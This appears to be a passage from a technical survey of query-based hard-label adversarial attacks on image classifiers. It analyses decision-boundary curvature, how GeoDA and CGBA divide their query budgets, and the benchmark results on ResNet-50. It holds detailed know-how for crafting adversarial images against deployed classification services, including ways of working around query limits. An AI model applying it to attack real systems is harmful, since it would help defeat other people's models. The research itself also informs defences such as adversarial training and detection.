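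Using the angle fixes much of the argument. By the cosine formula, the distance on a flat boundary falls as 1/√N when N is much smaller than d, which is always the case for an ImageNet attack in the full space. Theorem 2 assumes the same dependence, and the exponent 2/3 follows from it. Once N is much larger than d, the excess distance is about 0.79 r d/N. Repeating the Lagrange calculation with 1/N in place of 1/√N gives a growth factor of λ^(−1/2), which is 1.29 for λ = 0.6. This case matters for small images such as those in CIFAR-10, which have only 3,072 values, because rounds with several thousand probes are already close to it.

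The flat-boundary formula also gives the distance GeoDA would reach if only the last round mattered. The table compares this distance with the reported full-space medians, taking DeepFool's 0.16 as the minimum distance.

| Budget | Probes in the last round | Flat-boundary distance ÷ minimum | GeoDA's median ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 332 | 27 | 73 |
| 5,000 | 1,493 | 12.6 | 21 |
| 20,000 | 5,822 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

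With six rounds, the attack's final distance is 2.7 times what a flat boundary would allow, and with fourteen rounds the gap nearly disappears. We would expect this from Theorem 2 if the early rounds remove the effect of curvature and the last estimate determines the rest. The near-perfect match at 20,000 queries is probably partly luck, because DeepFool's distance comes from a different set of images and the query counts for GeoDA's medians are uncertain.

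A harder problem for Theorem 3 is the simplification that r_i is constant. While the excess is much larger than r, the distance falls by roughly the factor λ in each round, so λ^(−i) r_i hardly changes and the unsimplified formula gives nearly equal rounds. With a starting distance of 50, a minimum of 0.16 and λ = 0.6, the sixth round should get only 2% more probes than the fifth, and the tenth 10% more than the ninth. The growth factor gets close to 1.41 only after about fourteen rounds. For a budget of 1,000 queries, the unsimplified formula therefore gives a division close to the equal one that did worse in the experiments.

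Giving later rounds more queries may still be a good idea. Theorem 2 assumes that an error in an early round shrinks by the factor λ, but on a nearly flat boundary it shrinks much faster, because the normal at the next point is almost the same wherever that point is. The last round should then get a larger share of the queries than the theorem gives it. Rahmati and colleagues' justification, that noise matters less while there is still a lot to gain, doesn't depend on the theorem either.

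### Why 0.6 is not a measurement of curvature

If λ = (κr)², a contraction factor of 0.6 means that κr is about 0.77, so the boundary's radius of curvature would be only 1.3 times its distance from the image. (Under the formula printed in the paper, no value of the curvature would give 0.6.) A sphere of that radius does not fit the experiments, whether it curves toward the image or away from it.

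If the boundary is a sphere that bends away from the image, the wrong-class region is a ball, and a search from the image reaches it only by going in a direction within 34 degrees of the best one. Estimating the normal that accurately in the full space takes about 500,000 probes, so GeoDA would have missed in every round. If the sphere instead surrounds the image, its farthest point is only 1.6 times as far away as its nearest. Even a random direction would then give a perturbation at most 60% larger than the minimum, but GeoDA's median perturbation after 20,000 queries was 6.6 times DeepFool's.

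The experiments do not rule out a boundary that has κr = 0.77 in a few directions and is almost flat in the others. But random errors would rarely point along those few directions, so the curvature there would hardly affect the best division of the queries. The tuned λ more likely reflects everything that makes an early round less useful than a late one, including noisy estimates, badly sized probes and the fixed 70-probe start.

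### Keeping the labels from earlier rounds

Much of the difficulty in dividing the budget arises because GeoDA discards each estimate after one search. Rahmati and colleagues suggest averaging the current estimate with those from earlier rounds and giving the recent ones more weight, but their published algorithm does not include this. On a flat boundary, an average weighted by the number of probes would be exactly as good as one large round, and the 1.9-fold penalty would disappear. On a curved boundary, the old estimates are slightly wrong, so they should count for less.

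Rahmati and Dai worked on both GeoDA and CGBA, but CGBA does not use the geometric rule. It gives round t 30√t probes. Not counting the boundary searches, 1,000 queries are enough for 13 rounds and 20,000 for about 100. In the longer attack, the last round has only 300 probes, or 1.5% of the total. A last round that small would work badly in GeoDA, because 300 probes on a flat boundary lead to 28 times the minimum distance.

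CGBA can divide its queries among many short rounds because it searches in the plane that contains both the new estimate and the line from the image to the current boundary point, rather than along the new estimate alone. On a flat boundary the search finds the nearest boundary point in that plane, so the new direction is the best combination of the old direction and the new estimate. If the errors in the two are independent, the labels from all rounds add up as though the attacker had collected them in one. Splitting the budget then loses almost no information, and the short rounds let the attacker follow the curve of the boundary. Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer attack, TtBA, that also uses a weighted combination of the current direction and the estimated normal.

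Short rounds also help because the best adversarial image so far does not improve while the attacker collects probes. Under GeoDA's rule, the longest wait is the last, when the attacker uses nearly 6,000 of 20,000 queries before the final search. If the service blocks the attacker during that wait, those queries are wasted, unless the attacker stops probing and saves a few queries for an early search. *SurFree* has no such waits because it estimates no normals, and its 2021 paper reports that distortion falls faster over the first few hundred to a thousand queries. Reza and colleagues dispute the conclusion that normals are not worth the queries needed to estimate them. Their results suggest that the problem is how an attack uses the estimate.

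## How flat are the boundaries of real classifiers?

Other researchers have directly measured the curvature of trained networks' decision boundaries, which GeoDA's tuned contraction factor does not do. Their results are easy to misread because a boundary can be flat by one measure of curvature and far from flat by another.

### Directional curvature, mean curvature and balls

Take a boundary point and one direction v along the boundary. The plane that contains v and the normal cuts the boundary in a curve, and the curvature of that curve is the boundary's curvature in direction v. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, compute it from F, the network's score for one class minus its score for the other, which is zero on the boundary. For a v of length 1,

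κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖,

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. At each point there are d − 1 perpendicular directions, the principal directions, whose curvatures κ₁, κ₂, … determine the curvature in every other direction. Their average, the mean curvature, is also the average of κ(v) over random directions v.

The κ in GeoDA's theorem is defined by fitting balls, so it also depends on how close another part of the boundary is. The table compares the definitions for four boundaries in 150,528 dimensions.

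| Boundary | Largest directional curvature | Mean curvature | κ from balls | Offset b for probes of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten directions with curvature 1, the rest flat | 1 | 0.00007 | at least 1 | 0.01 |
| Sphere of radius 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| Two parallel planes 0.2 apart | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The last column shows how much each boundary disturbs the normal estimate. Near x_B, the boundary rises above its tangent plane by ½(κ₁u₁² + κ₂u₂² + …), where u_i is the sideways movement in principal direction i. A random probe of length L moves about L/√d in each direction, so the average rise is ½L² times the mean curvature. The probe's movement along the normal is also only about L/√d. Measured in those units, the boundary has shifted by

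b = ½ L √d × mean curvature.

This has the same effect as the offset b from an imprecise binary search. The sphere of radius 100 curves only slightly, but its offset of 1.9 means the attacker needs about 40 times as many probes. The boundary with ten sharply curved directions requires almost no extra probes, because a random probe hardly moves in any of the ten.

Rahmati and colleagues base GeoDA on low *mean* curvature without explaining why the mean is the right measure. It is right for random probes and for the early searches, which move mostly in random directions. The most sharply curved directions matter mainly in the last rounds.

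### The 2016 evidence: random subspaces

Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, who co-wrote both qFool and GeoDA, had worked with Fawzi on evidence that boundaries are flat. In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues tested a consequence of flatness rather than calculating κ, which they considered difficult to approximate in high dimensions.

If the boundary is a hyperplane, an attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one in the full space. The paper proves that this stays approximately true for a curved boundary if κr is below about 0.2 m/d, where κ is the curvature and r is the distance to the boundary. When m is one hundredth of d, this condition requires a radius of curvature at least about 500 times the distance.

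The experiment used 1,000 images for each of four networks. For each image, it measured the ratio of the smallest perturbation found in a random subspace to the smallest found in the full space, then divided that ratio by √(d/m). A hyperplane would give a result of 1.

| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
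| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

These ratios are very close to 1, and Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the boundaries have limited curvature. Their theorem shows that low curvature leads to a ratio near 1, but it doesn't rule out a ratio near 1 when the boundary is strongly curved in some directions.

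The ratios measure the boundary's mean curvature, so a few sharply curved directions would barely change them. The sideways part of a perturbation in a random subspace points in a random direction, so a slightly curved boundary changes the ratio to about 1 + ½ (d/m) r × mean curvature. For VGG-19, an excess of 4% at m/d = 1/100 gives r × mean curvature ≈ 0.0008, or an average radius of curvature 1,250 times the distance to the boundary. With that value, the formula predicts 1.00, 1.01, 1.01, 1.03 and 1.04 across the row, close to what the experiment found.

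If VGG-19's boundary is about 0.20 from a typical image, as DeepFool's result suggests, its mean curvature is about 0.004. Probes of length 1 would then have an offset of 0.8, and the attacker would need nearly twice as many as for a flat boundary. With probes of length 0.1, the attacker would need less than 1% more.

The experiment tests the boundary only out to about ten times the length of the minimum perturbation, which is how long the perturbation is in a subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions. GeoDA's final median at 20,000 queries is 6.6 times the minimum, which is within this range. But its median at 1,000 queries is 73 times the minimum, and the starting point from random noise is perhaps 300 times. The mean curvature must be different at those distances, because random noise does change the label, and it would never reach the boundary if the boundary kept bending away from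 the image at the same rate.

Fawzi and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. Each slice contained the shortest perturbation and one random direction, and the boundary looked almost straight except where two rival classes met. For one classifier, the curvature they measured from the slices was low enough to satisfy their condition for m/d = 1/1,000, which implies a radius of curvature at least 5,000 times the distance to the boundary. Because the second direction was random, each slice also shows roughly the mean curvature and would usually miss a few sharply curved directions.

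The theorem treats each pair of classes separately, so it doesn't cover corners between rival classes. An untargeted attack counts every wrong label the same, so a hard-label attacker can't separate the rival classes. Suppose the right label holds wherever a < 1 and b < 1, with one rival class beyond each line. No ball inside this region can touch the corner (1, 1), so the ball radius there is zero and κ is infinite, even though the classifier is linear. GeoDA's convergence theorem requires κr < 1, so it does not apply to the boundary the attacker faces.

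### A few directions that do bend

In the 2017 study, Fawzi and colleagues measured directional curvature itself. They used two networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and NiN, and calculated all the principal curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 validation images. Averaged over the images, the large majority were close to zero, and a small number were clearly positive or negative. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), also concludes that the boundary near an image is flat along most directions.

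These results are compatible with *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), which finds theoretically that a boundary can become exponentially more curved as a network gets deeper. That analysis tracks the largest principal curvature in networks with random weights. A trained network could have a few very curved directions and still have a low mean curvature.

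Many of the curved directions are the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions these had most in common. The boundary also curved strongly along the leading directions near other images. These look like small patches of stripes. LeNet was much more sensitive to noise within the subspace spanned by the 200 directions than to noise outside it.

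Adversarial perturbations lie largely in the same subspace. The part of the perturbation inside it had 0.64 of the full length for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, compared with about 0.25 for a random vector (√(200/3,072)). So the normal that the attacker is looking for tends to point along the directions in which the boundary bends.

This could hurt attacks that draw their probes from a subspace. The subspace helps only if it contains more of the normal than a random subspace would, and it may then contain more of the curved directions too. If a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions contained all the curved directions, the mean curvature within it would be 16 times that of the full space, and probes of the same length would have four times the offset. Whether low image frequencies have this problem depends on how much of the striped patterns they include, which Fawzi and colleagues did not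 test.

The curvatures also lean to one side. Near a clean image they are mostly negative, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image as one moves sideways. An image that has just crossed the boundary sees the same surface from the other side, where the sign is reversed. Fawzi and colleagues used this to detect adversarial images by the sign of the mean curvature, which was as expected for 97% of original and 96% of perturbed images on LeNet, and for 94% and 93% on NiN. (Their table prints the signs the other way round, but the text and the detection algorithm agree with each other.)

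For the ImageNet test, they estimated the mean curvature by averaging κ(v) over random directions, and took the second derivatives at the image instead of at the boundary. On GoogLeNet, with the best threshold, the detector was right more than 95% of the time. This supports the same bias in the sign of the curvature on a large network, but doesn't measure how large the curvature is. Detection got worse when they made the perturbations two or five times as long, so the sign is reliable only close to the boundary.

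The VGG ratios above 1 in the 2016 experiment are also consistent with a boundary that bends away from the image, which lengthens the perturbation in a random subspace. A boundary that wraps around the image would shorten it.

Targeted attacks start at distances comparable to those between photographs, where the boundary is not one flat surface. The 2017 study found that a mixture of two images from the same class kept its label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. One straight line between two images of the same class passed through four other classes.

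### Flat pieces joined at bends

The formula for κ(v) doesn't work on a ReLU network, because the network's boundary consists of flat pieces. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* explains that such a network computes one linear function, Γx + β, for all inputs that activate the same units. The second derivatives are therefore zero on each piece and don't exist at the bends.

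Suppose we add one ReLU unit to the two-pixel classifier, so that the label is right whenever 3a + 4b + max(0, a − 3) is below 17. The boundary's normal points along (3, 4) where a < 3, as before, and along (4, 4) where a > 3. The boundary turns by 8.1 degrees at (3, 2) and is straight everywhere else.

*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines the curvature of such a boundary as this angle between neighbouring pieces, which depends on their slopes but not their offsets. According to one of the paper's propositions, the boundary curves more where few ReLU units are active than where most are.

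The two normals in the example differ by (1, 0), which is the direction of the unit's input weights. Attacks that copy a network's weights from hard labels rely on this. They find points where the boundary bends and measure the normals on both sides. If two bends come from the same first-layer unit, the difference between the normals at one bend is parallel to the difference at the other, so the four normals span at most three dimensions. The extraction paper uses a check of this kind to group bends by unit.

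Measuring individual bends this precisely takes many queries. The extraction used about 21 million for the first layer of a small network with 64 inputs, roughly a thousand times GeoDA's largest query budget.

For an adversarial attack, the useful quantity is how far the boundary's normal turns over the distance the attack covers. The 8.1-degree bend is 0.14 radians, which is a curvature of 0.14 over a stretch of length 1 and 0.014 over a stretch of length 10. Many small bends add up if they turn the same way and mostly cancel if their directions are random. A thousand bends of 0.01 degrees each would turn the normal by 10 degrees in the first case, but typically by only 0.3 degrees in the second.

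If the probes are small enough to stay on one flat piece of the boundary, the attacker can estimate that piece's normal without curvature error. But the search then crosses a much larger area, where the average normal may be different, so very small probes don't make the estimate any more useful for a long search.

The bend at (3, 2) makes κ infinite, as does a corner between two rival classes. κ is also infinite for almost any ReLU network, because its boundary has similar bends. The theorems of Fawzi and colleagues assume a smooth boundary. GeoDA's theorem requires a finite κ, so for ResNet-50, which is a ReLU network, it can hold only for a smoothed version of the boundary.

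There are still two ways to measure curvature. One is to compare gradients at points a small distance apart, which makes the result depend on that distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group did this, according to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026). The other is to replace the ReLU units with smooth ones, as Paiton and colleagues did.

### The 2026 measurements

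Paiton and colleagues studied ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10. They used one version of each with standard training and one with adversarial training, in which the network is also trained on adversarial examples (here with perturbations of length up to 0.5). For the curvature measurements they trained versions with ELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU, and report that the change had little effect on accuracy.

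The study used 100 test images, ten from each class, and had full access to the networks. For each image, an optimiser searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for up to 49 more, each the shortest one perpendicular to all those before it. The study also sampled 100 random directions within the resulting subspaces and found the boundary along each by binary search.

The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the boundary was within a given distance in the nearest direction and in the tenth. (Paiton and colleagues list accuracies, and dividing these by each network's accuracy on clean images gives the counts.)

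| Distance | Standard, nearest | Standard, tenth | Adversarially trained, nearest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A single hyperplane could not produce the columns for the standard network. If the boundary were a hyperplane at distance r, the sum of (r/D)² over any set of perpendicular directions would be at most 1, where D is the distance to the hyperplane along each direction. For at least 43 of the 100 images, the nearest boundary point is more than 0.1 away and the boundary is within 0.25 in all ten directions, so the sum is more than 10 × 0.4² = 1.6.

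Nine flat boundaries, one for each rival class, could still account for ten directions, so the counts do not prove that any one boundary bends. They do limit the flatness assumption, though, because an attacker may meet several surfaces with quite different normals within a short distance of an image, and an estimate made on one does not help with the others.

For the curvature, Paiton and colleagues took 50 images and measured the principal curvatures at boundary points in ten directions per image. They plot the values rather than tabulating them, so their results are comparisons:

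- Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures.
- In standard networks, the mean curvature near an image tended to be negative, which matches the 2017 finding that the boundary bends away from the image.
- Curvature was notably larger within the subspaces of nearby adversarial directions than within random subspaces.
- The mean curvature was higher at boundary points close to an image than at points between two test images.

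The last result and the observation by Brendel and colleagues that the boundary gets flatter as the attack approaches the original image can both be right, though they seem to conflict. An attack depends on the curvature multiplied by the distance, and a standard network's nearest boundary point is only about 0.1 away. Even if the curvature there were ten times higher than at a point 5 units away, the boundary would be five times flatter relative to the attack's distance.

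Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature were wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be one over the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the formula from *Exponential expressivity* had an average error of 0.1. That would be the error if nine of the ten values were right and the tenth, along the normal, were zero. The other results for this formula fit the same explanation. Fawzi and colleagues count only the nonzero values, so this error would not affect their results.

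The formula did far worse when the gradient was not scaled to length 1, with errors of up to about 150,000. The 2017 preprint prints the formula without this scaling. But it describes the matrix involved as a projection onto the boundary's tangent space, which is true only for a gradient of length 1, so the omission may be shorthand. If the calculation also left out the scaling, the largest curvatures it produced would be unreliable.

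### What adversarial training changes

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattened the boundary both near images and between them, especially near images. Flatness depended much more on training method than on architecture or accuracy. A smaller test on WideResNet-70-16, with ten images and eight directions per image, gave largely the same profiles, as did most of the experiments on handwritten digits.

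The effect on an attack is less clear because adversarial training also moves the boundary farther away, from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1 for the typical image in the table. Curvature times distance therefore falls only if the curvature drops by more than a factor of five to ten. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimates curvature from labels alone, in units of the attacker's current distance, and also finds lower values for robust networks.

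The difference between the two kinds of training was also smaller in random subspaces than in adversarial ones, so random probes and early searches should benefit less from the flattening than the plots for adversarial directions suggest.

Adversarial training may also add corners to the boundary. It made the mix of nearby wrong labels more even for eight of the ten original classes on ResNet-50 and for six on WideResNet-70-16. The boundary with each rival class may be flatter, but an untargeted attacker has more of these boundaries nearby, and the normal changes abruptly wherever two of them meet.

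## What fails when the boundary bends, and what repairs it?

Curvature can undermine both the probes that a flat-boundary attack uses to estimate the normal and the search that relies on that estimate. The probes are easier to repair than the search.

### Lopsided labels

As the previous section showed, a curved boundary affects the labels as if x_B lay a short distance off the boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every coordinate and H is the mean curvature, that distance, in units of σ, is

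b = ½ σ (d − 1) H.

When the boundary bends, one label outnumbers the other among the probes, and the useful part of the estimate shrinks by the factor exp(−b²/2). Only the product of σ and H matters, so an attacker can offset ten times the curvature by making the probes a tenth as large.

The table uses the mean curvature of about 0.004 that the random-subspace experiment implied for VGG-19, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

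| σ per pixel value | Offset b | Probes with a wrong label | Probes needed, compared with a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.06 | 48% | 1× |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 38% | 1.1× |
| 0.0039 (one step of 1/255) | 1.2 | 12% | 4× |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 8,600× |

Most queries here return the right label because the boundary bends away from the image. The third row matters for a service that accepts only ordinary image files and so rounds smaller noise away. The attacker needs about four times as many queries against such a service.

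An uneven split of labels weakens the estimate of the normal but doesn't necessarily tilt it. A quadratically curved boundary has the same height at sideways offsets u and −u, so the sideways parts of the probes cancel on average and the estimate still converges to the true normal. If the boundary bends more on one side than on the other, the estimate tilts away from the normal.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* sets a much stricter limit on probe size. Its second theorem guarantees that the expected estimate has a cosine with the true normal of at least 1 − (9/8)(Kδd)², where δ is the probe length and K is an upper limit on the boundary's curvature in any direction. This bound is useful only if δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For a sphere with curvature 0.004, the probes would have to be shorter than 0.0016, whereas b stays below 1 up to a length of 1.3. The theorem is stricter because it covers the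 worst case, in which every probe mislabelled by curvature pushes the estimate in the same direction.

The binary search leaves x_B a short distance τ from the boundary, which adds wrong labels, with an offset of τ/σ. Where the boundary bends away from the image, curvature adds right labels, and the two offsets cancel when σ = √(2τ/((d − 1)H)). GeoDA chooses the noise level that splits the labels evenly, which is this value, so its rule works even though the boundary is not flat.

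If the boundary wraps around the image instead, both effects add wrong labels and the offset cannot fall below √(2τ(d − 1)|H|). No noise level then gives an even split, but the attacker can make τ smaller. Two more binary-search queries cut τ to a quarter, which halves the smallest possible offset and takes far fewer queries than adding thousands of probes.

### A search that misses

The second failure can happen even when the attacker knows the normal exactly. Suppose the wrong-class region is a ball of radius 2 whose nearest point is 1 away from the image. Its centre is then 3 away, so a ray from the image hits the ball only if the sine of its angle to the line from the image to the centre is at most 2/3.

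Suppose the attacker starts at a point where a line from the image just grazes the ball, at distance √5 ≈ 2.24. The normal there points at the ball's centre and is perpendicular to the grazing line. The sine of the angle between this normal and the line from the image to the centre is 0.745, so a search from the image in the normal's direction misses the ball.

By the rule derived for GeoDA's rounds, each round multiplies the sine of the error by r_t/R, where r_t is the current distance and R the radius of the ball. The outcome therefore depends on whether the attacker starts closer than R:

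| Starting distance | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 1.63 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.01 | 2.11 | misses | – |
| 2.24 | misses | – | – |

GeoDA's convergence theorem requires only that κr be below 1, where r is the *smallest* distance to the boundary. In this example κr is 0.5, and the attack still fails from three of the four starting points. It never gets closer from 2.00, and it ends in a miss from 2.01 and 2.24. The proof in Rahmati and colleagues' supplement assumes that r_t is below R, which is a condition on the starting distance. The claim holds for the ball if that condition replaces κr < 1. But the condition is much harder to satisfy, because an attack that starts from random noise starts far away.

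Reza and colleagues analyse a similar case with a parabola. The image is at the origin, and the boundary is y = x²/(4h) + h, whose nearest point is at distance h. A line from the image grazes this curve at (2h, 2h), which is 2.83h away. The normal there points up and to the left at 45 degrees, and a search from the image in that direction reaches (−2h, 2h), at the same distance. The attack then alternates between these two points forever. If the parabola is any narrower, a search along the normal at its grazing point misses the boundary. The parabola bends most sharply at its tip, where the radius of curvature is 2h, so κr is again 0.5.

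### Why a poor estimate makes the boundary look sharper

These examples use exact normals and sharply curved boundaries. With a realistic number of probes, a much gentler curve can cause the same failure, because a ray far off the best direction travels a long way before it meets the boundary.

The table gives the distance at which a full-space search with N probes reaches the boundary, both for a flat boundary and for the surface of a ball 0.2 from the image. The ball has a radius of 250, which matches the mean curvature of 0.004.

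| Probes N | Flat boundary | Ball of radius 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 370 | 5.1 | misses |

With 5,000 probes, the curvature causes a 2% loss. With fewer than about 380, the search typically misses, even though κr is only 0.0008. GeoDA's first five rounds use from 70 to about 275 probes each, so all five would typically fail against this ball.

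Real boundaries cannot keep bending away at this rate (see the previous section). Still, the calculation shows why a boundary that is nearly flat near the image guarantees less than it seems to: a ray can miss the nearby region and reach a wrong label only much farther out. GeoDA's published pseudocode has no step that rejects such a long perturbation.

### Searching along a semicircle

An attacker can avoid misses by staying near a boundary point it already has. HopSkipJump steps from that point along the estimated normal into the wrong-class region, then searches along the straight line back towards the image. Targeted qFool does the same with a fixed step. The Tangent Attack of Ma and colleagues (2021) instead moves to the point where a line from the image touches an imaginary hemisphere around the boundary point. SurFree uses no normals and searches along a semicircle in a plane it picks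 using random directions.

CGBA, the curvature-aware geometric black-box attack of Reza and colleagues, combines SurFree's semicircle with GeoDA's estimated normal. In each round, the attacker works in the plane spanned by v, the direction from the image to the current boundary point, and ŵ, the estimated normal at that point. The attacker draws a semicircle in this plane, on the side ŵ points to, with its diameter running from the image to the boundary point, and searches along it for the place where the label changes.

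A point on the semicircle, seen from the image at an angle ψ from v, is at distance

r_t cos ψ,

where r_t is the current distance. This follows from Thales' theorem, by which any point on a semicircle sees the diameter at a right angle. The formula also explains why the search cannot make things worse: cos ψ is never more than 1, so no point on the path is farther away than the current one.

The search also always finds a boundary crossing, whatever the boundary's shape. At ψ = 0 the path is at the current boundary point, which has a wrong label, and as ψ approaches 90 degrees it nears the image itself, which has the right label. The label must therefore change somewhere in between. If it changes more than once, the attacker finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the best.

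The attacker queries the semicircle at 45 degrees, then 67.5, then 78.75 and so on until the classifier returns the correct label. A binary search over the angle then narrows the interval containing the crossing until its endpoints are 0.0001 apart. This takes about 15 queries at a distance of 2 and about 20 at a distance of 50. In the first round, which has only 30 probes, the search accounts for a large part of the queries.

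### The best point in the plane

On a flat boundary, the semicircle search finds the nearest boundary point in its plane. The boundary cuts the plane in a straight line through the current boundary point, and the point on this line nearest to the image is where a perpendicular from the image meets it. The nearest point therefore forms a right angle with the image and the current boundary point, so by Thales' theorem it lies on the semicircle whose diameter joins those two points.

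In the two-pixel example, the plane is the whole space, so the search reaches the true minimum of 2 even though the estimate is 13.5 degrees off. A straight search along the same estimate stops at 2.06.

In 150,528 dimensions the plane rarely contains the true normal w, but the semicircle search still benefits from the labels of earlier rounds, because v depends on them. If v and ŵ have cosines of a and c with w and their errors are independent, the best direction in the plane has a cosine of about √(a² + c²) with w. If an attacker at 15 times the minimum distance spends another 1,000 probes, a straight search would again end at about 15 times the minimum. The semicircle search would end at about 11 times, the same as a straight search using a single estimate from 2,000 probes.

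On the ball of radius 2, where the straight search from the grazing point missed, the semicircle search reduces the distance from 2.24 to 1.09 in one round. On the parabola, it reduces the distance from 2.83h to 1.12h. Reza and colleagues report the second result as a 60.3% reduction over the straight search, which made no progress. (The equation they print for this case should have −h² instead of +h², but their solution is correct.) They chose an extreme starting point, so the percentage is an illustration rather than a typical gain.

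They also compared the two searches on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, starting both from the same first boundary point with the same estimated normal. The semicircle search found much smaller perturbations, no matter how many queries they used to estimate the normal.

On a flat boundary, the two searches should have given nearly equal results. The first boundary point comes from random noise, so v has a cosine of only about 1/388 with the true normal. At 70 probes, adding v would shorten the perturbation by about 1%. The large margin therefore probably means that the boundary bends, at least over the long distance the first search covers.

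### CGBA-H, for narrow regions

The semicircular path finds the best point in its plane only when the boundary is straight in that plane. If the wrong-class region is narrow, the path may leave it soon after the current boundary point, and the round makes little progress.

Curvature matters most in targeted attacks, where only one class counts as success. Reza and colleagues drew the boundary in the plane of v and ŵ for five untargeted and five targeted attacks, using 400 queries to estimate each normal. The untargeted boundaries were only slightly curved, while the targeted ones bent sharply around narrow regions. This is a small sample, but Liu and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about targeted attacks when they dropped the long search from the targeted version of qFool.

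The variant CGBA-H starts from the other end of the angle. If θ is the angle between v and ŵ, the attacker queries the semicircle at θ/2, then θ/4, then θ/8, until a point has the wanted label. That point lies inside the region, and the attacker then searches from it straight towards the image. The two variants compare as follows when the normal is exact:

| Search | Flat boundary, minimum 1, start at 2 | Ball of radius 2, minimum 1, start at 2.24 |
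|---|---|---|
| Straight along the normal | 1.00 | misses |
| CGBA | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| CGBA-H | 1.15 | 1.00 |

CGBA-H's perfect score on the ball is partly luck, because the direction at half of θ happens to point almost at the centre. The trade-off still holds in general, since CGBA-H stops short of the best direction on a flat boundary, but on a curved one its straight search can go deeper than the semicircle.

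### Results

Reza and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks with 1,000 images per network, or 1,000 image pairs for targeted attacks, but did not run qFool. These are median L2 distances on ResNet-50.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 63.09 | 31.94 | 7.87 |
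| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

For untargeted attacks, the two variants perform almost equally well, and both do much better than the other attacks. At 20,000 queries, GeoDA's perturbation is 3.7 times as long as CGBA's on ResNet-50 and 3.3 to 4.3 times as long on the other three networks, which include a vision transformer.

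In targeted attacks, CGBA does worse than HopSkipJump up to 7,500 queries, as expected if the semicircle keeps leaving a narrow region. It overtakes HopSkipJump by 10,000 queries, when the boundary point is close enough for the boundary to look flatter. CGBA-H is the best of these attacks at every budget.

At 20,000 queries, GeoDA's median in this table is about twice the one in its own paper, though the two agree at 1,000. Rahmati and colleagues report subspace medians of 8.16, 2.51 and 1.01 at the same three budgets. The two papers' HopSkipJump figures are close throughout, with 1.85 against 1.79 at the largest budget. Since the papers share authors, a careless baseline is not the obvious explanation, but different subspaces or probe sizes could account for the gap. Against the figure in GeoDA's own paper, CGBA's lead at 20,000 queries is 1.7-fold.

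The attacks also drew their probes from different subspaces. HopSkipJump and the Tangent Attack used all pixel values, while CGBA used low frequencies only, reducing each side of the image by a factor of 4. Reza and colleagues varied this factor on 100 images, and CGBA's medians show how much the subspace contributes:

| Reduction of each side | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 10.49 | 2.07 | 1.19 |
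| 4 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 4.72 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 4.81 | 1.65 | 1.41 |

At 1,000 queries, raising the dimension-reduction factor from 4/3 to 4 halves the perturbation. At 10,000 queries, it reduces the perturbation by only a quarter, and even smaller subspaces do harm because they leave out too much of the true normal. Even with a factor of 4/3, which keeps more than half the dimensions, CGBA's perturbation at 10,000 queries is 1.19, about half of HopSkipJump's 2.49. The two results come from different images, but they suggest that the search accounts for much of the gain at larger budgets.

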